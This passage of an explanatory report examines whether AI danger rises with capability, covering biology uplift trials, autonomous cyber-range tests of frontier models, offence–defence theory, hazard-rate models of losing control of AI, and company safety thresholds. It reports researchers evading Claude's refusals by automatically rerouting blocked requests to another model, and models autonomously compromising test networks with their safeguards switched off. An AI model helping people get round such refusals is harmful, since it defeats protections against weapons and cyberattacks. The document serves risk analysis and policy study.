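The forecasters then considered imaginary repeats of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of success therefore added about 0.020 percentage points of risk between the first two cases and 0.024 between the last two, which is close to a proportional relation between novices' skill and danger. This does not settle the scaling assumption, because the forecasts are opinions and novices' skill might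 itself rise slowly or quickly as AI improves.

The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to rise slowly. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

### How often the advice was wrong

When the trial's results came out, some people thought they confirmed that practical skill was the main obstacle, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published the reanalysis mentioned earlier, which gives some support to the second explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the second core task, the only one on which the AI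 group had done worse. Part of that task was planning that required no practical skill, so a good model should have been able to do it.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, but their notebooks showed that only 29 of those 60 followed a plan that could have worked in their final attempts. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choices, though many had requested the wrong materials along with the right ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, that count made it look as though nearly four in five had failed at the practical work.

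Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, roughly double the 21% implied by the original count. The models often gave wrong advice and performed badly on poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes.

If all 77 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 32 successes instead of 12, or 2.7 times as many. This rough estimate of the effect of better advice is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a good plan in 2025 may also have been better at practical work. Better planning would also do little for the third core task if most of the difficulty there was practical. But the estimate could be too low, because newer models might give better help during the practical work.

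If bad advice was the main bottleneck, uplift could rise sharply between 2025 and 2026 and then level off as practical skill became the limit.

### Why a 2025 result may not last

The Active Site trial measured uplift at one level of capability, so it cannot show how uplift changes as capability rises. A small effect in 2025 fits the sceptic's view that practical skill will always be the obstacle, but it also fits uplift that starts small and accelerates, or that stays small until capability passes a threshold. The reanalysis makes the sceptic's explanation less convincing, but it did not test whether novices would do better with newer models.

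A second trial with the same tasks and better models would show whether uplift had grown. Researchers would need at least a third trial to tell whether the growth was speeding up or slowing down, and they would have to place all three sets of models on a common scale of capability. The groups would also need to be larger, or the tasks easier, because another trial with nine completions would leave intervals too wide to show how uplift changes with capability.

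METR proposes running such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one major biology benchmark and about $400,000 for another, the Virology Capabilities Test. METR considers the shortage of people who can organise trials a bigger obstacle than money. Time is also limited, because companies typically have days or a few weeks between finalising a model's training and deciding how to release it. METR suggests continuing to test each new model on benchmarks and using the trials to check what the scores mean.

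That arrangement works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial, which is not possible with open-weight models. Because safeguards can take months to build, METR also recommends that companies develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

We also don't know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps people elsewhere. People may get better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make the same models more useful. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people in that group who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at the first core task, so training people to use AI better might help less than it seems.

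### Help for experts

Every trial described so far tested novices. AI may be more useful to people who already have training, because they can ask precise questions, notice bad advice and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this could explain why AI has helped trained researchers work faster but did little for the participants in their own trial. After testing OpenAI's 2026 models, SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a serious concern.

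The size of an uplift can be misleading without the starting point. Suppose AI triples the chance of success for 10,000 novices, from 0.01% to 0.03%, and raises it by half for 100 experts, from 20% to 30%. On average, the novices would have two more successes in total and the experts ten more. The experts' larger gain matters for deliberate attacks only if some of them want to do harm, and Amodei thinks very few do. But a government programme can recruit or pressure scientists who would never attack anyone on their own.

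Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence that trained people seek such help. The report, published in September, covers misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. It includes five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biological work that could also have helped to develop weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed governments and other AI companies, and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company did not allege that the researchers intended harm.

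In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that one request was for help with a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company later found that the researchers were using an outside service that automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model, so Anthropic's refusal alone might not have stopped them from getting help.

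According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling" and described the work as state-sponsored. Anthropic was more cautious about what the researchers wanted, since the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. This ambiguity makes experts harder to screen than novices, because a trained scientist's request may look like ordinary research, whereas a beginner who asks for help with a dangerous project stands out. Fox Business quotes Anthropic's warning that sophisticated users exploit this to maintain "plausible deniability".

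The five cases show that trained people seek this kind of help, which no trial of novices could have shown. They do not measure uplift, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they are not typical, and nobody knows what the researchers could have done without AI. The cases also did not involve the company's most capable models.

Measuring how much AI helps experts would be harder than measuring how much it helps novices. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the research is new, and that dual-use work needs closer supervision. It recommends starting pilot studies now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

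## Attack and defence in computer security

Biology trials are slow and expensive because people have to do the work by hand. In computer security, an AI system can do nearly all of the work itself. It needs a computer and a network connection but no scarce materials, it often learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and it usually loses little when an attempt fails. If danger rises quickly with capability in any field, it should in this one. But cyberattacks are less likely than biological attacks to kill people, as Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the field is a better guide to how fast danger can grow than to how large it can become.

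### The 2026 tests

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company with weak defences. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026.

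AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but planted none in this one. The work took five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

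AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
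| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies', so the models had less to search but fewer ways in.

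The models had no internet access, and AISI regards their performance as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability.

The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) had estimated that each success on The Last Ones would cost $2,900 to $3,500, and that a human expert could do the same job more reliably for $1,750 to $2,625. At the hourly rates Bowley used, $168 buys about an hour of that expert's time. His conclusion was reasonable for the models he considered, but it was out of date in less than eight months.

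### Sudden result, steady progress

*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) describes the change from no successes to success on every attempt as a jump. But a range is an all-or-nothing test, so small gains in reliability can produce a large jump in results, as they did in the earlier example of a 30-step task.

Progress on The Last Ones looks different depending on whether one counts steps or completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. The average number of steps rose by just over a third, but completing the whole attack was a new ability.

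A graded test of the OpenAI models also makes the change look less abrupt. The security company Irregular gave them 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a very large gain for one generation, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different instructions.

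A pass-or-fail test can't measure further progress once models always pass it. Both Astra models passed Zero Energy on every attempt, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost 61% less per success.

AISI tracks progress using time horizons like METR's, measured on a separate set of shorter security tasks at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and that it was unclear whether this was a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

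The test was also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

In a second series, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both series suggest that progress has sped up, but they track capability over time and do not measure how much danger each gain adds.

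Steady progress could explain the December result, depending on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete would have roughly tripled between April and December. That would be enough if Zero Energy is three times as hard, but if it is thirty times as hard, progress was faster than the trend. AISI says it is significantly harder but cannot put a number on the difference. The graded results and the step counts favour fast, fairly continuous improvement that crossed a pass mark, although the most recent models may well have been ahead of the trend.

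Whether a model passes a given mark also depends on the attacker's budget, since a model that fails with little computing power could pass with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attack improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

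A gradual improvement in attackers' skill can suddenly increase the danger to a single network, because an attack either gets through or does not. Across a whole economy, the danger should increase more smoothly, since some networks are much better protected than others and would become vulnerable at different times. However, a single flaw in software that many organisations share can expose all of them at once.

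### Hacking skill as a by-product

Hacking does not appear to be a separate skill that developers can leave out of a model while everything else improves. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of December 2026, before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

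Without the material, the new model gained 48 percentage points over Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57.5 points it would have gained with it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in their later training. The new model's later training included much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, across hundreds of subject areas. Much of the hacking skill therefore seems to have come with general ability, such as programming well and keeping track of a long task.

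The comparison has two weaknesses. The shared base may already have learned about hacking from ordinary text, in which case Moonshot removed only part of the relevant material. Scores near the maximum can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Here the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to an attacker who has to get many steps right. Still, if a skill more than doubles even when a developer deliberately holds it back, it is hard to make general progress without also making attackers more capable. The result supports a link between capability and danger, but one pair of models can't show whether the link is disproportionate.

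### What happens when both sides invest more

Better hacking tools also help the people who defend systems, because both sides look for the same flaws. The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack relative to how easy it is to defend. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. They started with a function that gives the attacker's chance of success for any pair of investments by the two sides. Growth in investment favours offence if that chance rises as both sides invest more, and defence if it falls.

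One of their examples is a ground invasion. When both armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole border and the invader can go through a gap. If both armies grow in the same proportion, the gaps eventually close. Growth therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

The other main example, the search for software flaws, follows the same pattern. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not fixed. When both sides search very little, the attacker probably finds nothing. When both search moderately, each finds some flaws the other has missed. When both search exhaustively, the defender has fixed almost everything the attacker finds.

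As a simplified example, suppose a program has 20 flaws, an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance *p* of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes each flaw it finds before anyone can use it. The chance that only the attacker finds a particular flaw is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
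| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

Here danger rises with capability, peaks and then falls. None of the four curves compared earlier has this shape. Someone who watched only the rise would see strong support for the scaling assumption, while watching only the fall would lead them to conclude that AI makes software safer.

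The decline depends on generous assumptions. One is that no new flaws appear, but programmers keep writing new code, and AI now writes a lot of it. Another is that attackers and defenders have equally good tools. Above all, defenders have to install fixes quickly. If they took months, an attacker at the 90% level could use about 18 of the 20 flaws in the meantime, instead of fewer than two.

Nobody knows which side of the peak today's software is on. Before capable AI, it was probably on the rising side. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 privately held methods of exploiting software flaws, estimated that other people discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of those flaws in a year. If two groups rarely find the same flaws, many must remain. Measuring the overlap between independent searches again now would be useful. If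 teams with the best models began to find mostly the same flaws in a program, that would suggest few were left for attackers or defenders to find, at least of the kind those models can find.

### The PHP flaws and the wider record

In October 2026, defenders won a race of this kind. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

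SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The break-ins show that the flaws were usable and that people were trying to use them, so a lack of interest alone does not explain why there was no wider disaster.

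The case fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, in which AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers use them. But defenders won partly because the people who looked first chose to report what they found. A criminal group running the same audit would have kept quiet. No mass attacks were reported, but a few careful ones could have gone unreported. The defence also disrupted major sites, which had to restrict their services while operators installed the fixes.

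The broader record in late 2026 is mixed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

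Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, partly because cheap, capable open models were available. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. So far, the increase seems to come from wider and cheaper access to known methods, rather than from original research like that done by the Astra models in AISI's test. Some of the increase may also come from existing criminals adopting AI tools, in which case the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise by more than the total number of attacks.

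Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to favour attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A company that lets an AI agent change its live systems risks breaking them, whereas an attacker may not care if they break. Chismon's concern is more about organisations than technology, and it is a good reason to doubt that equal access to AI would benefit both sides equally.

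Defenders can still gain a lot when they are free to act. In one two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several real flaws, including a serious one in their cloud system that nobody had noticed.

### Why biology may favour attackers for longer

Amodei thinks defence has at least some hope of keeping up with AI-assisted attacks on computers if people invest in it properly. He is less optimistic about biology. A disease can spread by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and organise their use across a huge population. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the damage will already have happened. He accepts that new technology could shift the balance, but until then he wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks.

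Defences can spread faster in computer security than in biology, partly because software is easy to copy. Programmers can send a finished fix to a million computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, factories, transport and people willing to take it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the public could not get the first doses until December. A faster design process would have saved at most a few days.

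In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, danger in biology might keep rising with investment long after it had started to fall in software. That would make biology the better case for the scaling assumption, provided attackers can get past the obstacles of skill and materials. Those obstacles are consistent with Amodei's asymmetry, because they make an attack hard to carry out, while the asymmetry concerns how hard it is to defend once an attack has succeeded.

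### Resilience and the order of inventions

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 with tighter safeguards, and Thesis9 reports that the company reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. If open-weight models continue to trail by the four to seven months described earlier, one without such limits could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so defenders may have longer than that.

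Resilience means being able to withstand or recover from an attack, whoever carries it out and whatever tools they use. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it over trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. For a company, resilience might mean keeping tested backups, putting critical systems on separate networks and installing security fixes promptly. These measures also help against human attackers, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if warnings about AI prove exaggerated.

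General protections can also work against diseases that nobody has identified. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner indoor air and protective equipment cut transmission by 40%, the tenth round has about six new cases. If they cut it by 55%, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Defence can have thresholds as well, and a moderate improvement near one can prevent most of the harm. Amodei recommends work on air purification, protective equipment, early detection and faster vaccine development.

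These measures are examples of differential technology development, an idea Bostrom introduced in the early 2000s. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defines it as influencing the relative timing of new technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. People can delay a risky technology or speed up a protective one. Protective technologies include changes that make a risky technology safer, defences against its misuse, and substitutes that provide similar benefits with less risk.

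Differential development aims to change the order in which technologies are invented, which speeding up all invention equally would not do. In the example with 20 flaws, if a defender at the 90% level searches and installs fixes first, the attacker has fewer than two flaws to use instead of about 18. The technology is the same in both cases, and only who gets it first and how quickly they act differ.

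The main objection, which comes from von Neumann, is that people cannot separate harmful techniques from useful ones. The models that found the PHP flaws for researchers could have found them for criminals, so speeding up the development of defensive tools also helps attackers. Restricting access partly answers this objection by letting approved defenders use the models before everyone else. But someone has to choose the defenders, and they are less likely to choose a small hospital or town council than a large technology company. Small hospitals and councils also tend to be slow to install fixes, so they may remain exposed even if experts get a long head start.

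Clean air and better detection are of little use to an attacker, so they avoid the problem of choosing whom to trust. But they need construction, manufacturing and years of public spending, which AI cannot speed up as easily as it can the search for software flaws.

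## How the assumption is built into forecasts, safety thresholds and law

Air filters, disease detection and other broad protections take years to build. Slowing AI development might give people time to build them, but it would also prolong their exposure to existing dangers. Forecasters who weigh these effects have to assume some relation between capability and danger, as do the companies and lawmakers who decide when a model needs stricter safeguards.

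### Hazard from time and hazard from progress

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. The rates over a period add up to the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11%.

In November 2026, the economist Li Gan published several papers that use hazard rates to study proposals for slowing AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows Bostrom in dividing the danger into two parts. State hazard accrues for every month that AI of a given capability is in use. Transition hazard, which Gan calls step hazard, accrues for every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Similarly, a mountaineer is at risk from cold and thin air for every day spent high up, and risks falling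 on every stretch of climbing.

Suppose AI passes through ten levels of capability and spends a month at each. Each month adds 0.01 of state hazard, and each level adds 0.01 of transition hazard. The total is 0.2, or an 18% chance of catastrophe. If developers go half as fast, the state hazard doubles to 0.2 and the transition hazard stays at 0.1, so the total is 0.3 and the chance rises to 26%. Slowing down makes people safer only if they use the extra time to reduce the hazards enough. In this example, safety research would have to cut both by more than a third.

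### What Gan's scenario assumes

Gan's scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In this scenario, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazards by the same proportion.

One input is the scaling assumption that danger per unit of capability grows exponentially, so a small gain at the end of the period is nine times as dangerous as an equal gain at the start. Another is that AI progress becomes 28 times as fast. Together, these assumptions raise the hazard about 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Faster progress contributes more to the increase than the greater danger of each gain.

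| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance if a government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause |
| Share of danger in the second half of the capability index | Three-quarters | Assumed |
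| Split between state and transition hazard | Half each | Assumed |
| Protection from a month of safety research | 8.3% less hazard afterwards | Fitted to the 40% figure |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed, in line with a measured trend |

None of the inputs about danger was measured. Gan calls the scenario's numbers judgements rather than estimates, and cites much lower figures from others. One group of forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%.

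### What changes when the curve changes

The case for an early pause would be almost as strong if danger rose in proportion to capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were still 75%, a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to about 43% by Gan's formulas, instead of 40%. A short pause would stop being worthwhile after 14.9 months of development, instead of 15.9.

The shape of the curve matters much more to anyone predicting the total danger from early experience. If danger per unit of capability stayed at its starting level, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 32%, compared with 75% under Gan's curve. A forecaster who assumed a straight line when Gan's curve was correct would underestimate the probability by more than half.

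Whether slowing AI progress helps depends mostly on how much protection safety research provides. Gan finds that if it provides none, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because AI would stay at each dangerous level for longer. Under the same assumption, making companies use older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points.

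Even then, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the chance, because the AI already in use would be too dangerous to keep using during the wait. The result also assumes that transition hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose more steeply, catching up quickly after a pause could add to the danger.

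Competition makes it harder to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three competing companies with three that follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The competitors finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, development takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither group would slow down.

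In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a domestic cap on monthly risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one worldwide. The cap delays the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up.

### From loss of control to dangerous technology

These percentages are about AI escaping human control, so they don't apply to weapons or engineered diseases, but some of the reasoning behind them does. A dangerous technology that many people can use creates state hazard, because people have new chances to misuse it every month. Research that could go disastrously wrong creates transition hazard, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn.

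Pausing AI training would do less to prevent misuse than to prevent the kind of failure in Gan's model. A company that stops training avoids the transition hazard from its next AI model, but people can keep misusing the ones it has already released, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Protection against misuse also takes longer to arrive. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard as soon as researchers have it, whereas a vaccine design protects nobody until the vaccine is made and administered.

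Gan's main scenario counts danger only until the period ends, partly on the assumption that a very capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe. Knowledge of how to make a weapon would remain dangerous after that. When Gan lets danger continue after the period ends, delays late in development become more useful, because any knowledge gained then also protects people afterwards. Defences against a lasting technology would also keep protecting people, if someone built them.

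### When faster growth lowers total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask the same question about technology in general. They start with a world in which all danger is state hazard. Civilisation passes through every level of technology once, and each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Faster growth shortens that time, which lowers the total hazard. A temporary burst of growth improves the chance of survival only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it falls too slowly, permanently faster growth can still make survival possible. If it never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. A catastrophe is also certain if civilisation stops for ever at a level with any hazard.

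The hazard might fall because rich societies can afford more safety. While people are poor, they gain a lot from extra consumption, so they accept dangerous technology. As they grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have a more valuable future to protect, so they give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in danger an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and later falls as countries grow richer.

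They write the hazard rate as a constant multiplied by *A*^α and *x*^β. *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and *x* is the share of this they actually consume instead of giving it up for safety. If α is above 1 and *x* stays the same, danger rises more than in proportion to technology. Long-term survival is still possible if two conditions hold:

- β is greater than α, so people could reduce the danger by keeping their consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.
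- The benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

When both hold and people choose safety spending well, faster growth lowers total risk even if α is above 1. A steep rise in danger is therefore not enough to justify slowing down. But the result is about technology in general, and *A* does not measure AI capability.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a hazard of 0.1% a year today that starts to fall in about 25 years. With these values, civilisation has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, and jumping forward ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the values partly for clarity, so the 0.7-point increase is not a forecast.

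The effect of faster development on total transition hazard depends on how the yearly hazard changes with speed. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly hazard, the total stays the same, as in the urn example. The total falls if the yearly hazard less than doubles, and rises if it more than doubles. Good safety policy can relax this condition, especially when one measure covers many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases covers every laboratory in a city, while safety equipment has to be installed in each one.

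When both kinds of hazard are present, faster growth lowers total risk if it reduces state hazard more than it increases transition hazard. According to the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in a business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may also be a safest finite speed if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

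The argument is weakest where protection does not speed up along with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety improves with time, however fast technology advances. Civilisation then has about a 14% chance of lasting indefinitely if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. Faster AI could create a similar problem, because treaties, courts and vaccine factories would not automatically speed up with research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that the Kuznets curve result applies to an economy with humans still in charge and can fail if people do not coordinate.

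The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people would accept in return for growth. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes an example in which AI makes people much richer but carries a 1% chance of ending the world each year, which adds up to 33% over 40 years. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption. If the benefits of consumption level off faster, Jones finds that they become much more cautious. The example keeps the yearly chance constant, but if it rose with capability, people would have reason to stop sooner.

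In a later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this is far too low because it leaves out regulation and spending with other purposes. Even so, the gap between the estimate and 1% of GDP is a reason to doubt that governments will spend on safety as readily as the Kuznets curve requires.

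### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety policies usually set capability levels at which stricter safeguards begin. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. Anthropic has used numbered safety levels, and in 2025 its third level covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

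A policy threshold can make sense even if danger rises gradually. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is sensible even though driving at 51 is barely more dangerous than driving at 49, and companies likewise need some point at which safeguards begin. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" does imply a jump in danger, because a new route to severe harm is a change in kind.

The evidence that a model has passed a threshold is stronger in computer security than in biology. AISI's computer-security tests support the "Critical" rating of OpenAI's Astra models. Anthropic, by contrast, had not shown that Claude Opus 4 needed its third level of safeguards when it applied them in May 2025, but it could not rule out that the model did. That was reasonable, given how little the novice trials could establish, but it means the date when the safeguards began doesn't show when the danger rose.

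One criticism of such policies is that a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it but have much weaker safeguards. Companies can answer this by setting thresholds early, though this may burden them with unnecessary safeguards. Another criticism is that companies that set and test their own thresholds have a commercial interest in the result. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for independent evaluation and for institutions that can keep estimates of risk up to date.

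The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how much each leading company adds to existential risk, and the government would cap that amount at, for example, 1% a month. Gan points out that a monthly cap only loosely limits the total risk. A combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies would allow up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The total is far lower in Gan's simulations of the best policies, because the hazard is usually well below the cap. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the cap can raise the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because AI spends years at dangerous levels just under the limit.

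Assessors would also need a reliable way to estimate the risk. Jackson and colleagues compare two methods. In the first, assessors describe particular scenarios and estimate how likely and how harmful each is. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on earlier events. A network can show that a late stage of an attack requires success at the earlier stages, and assessors can update it with test results. But experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, and there is no consensus on the best method.

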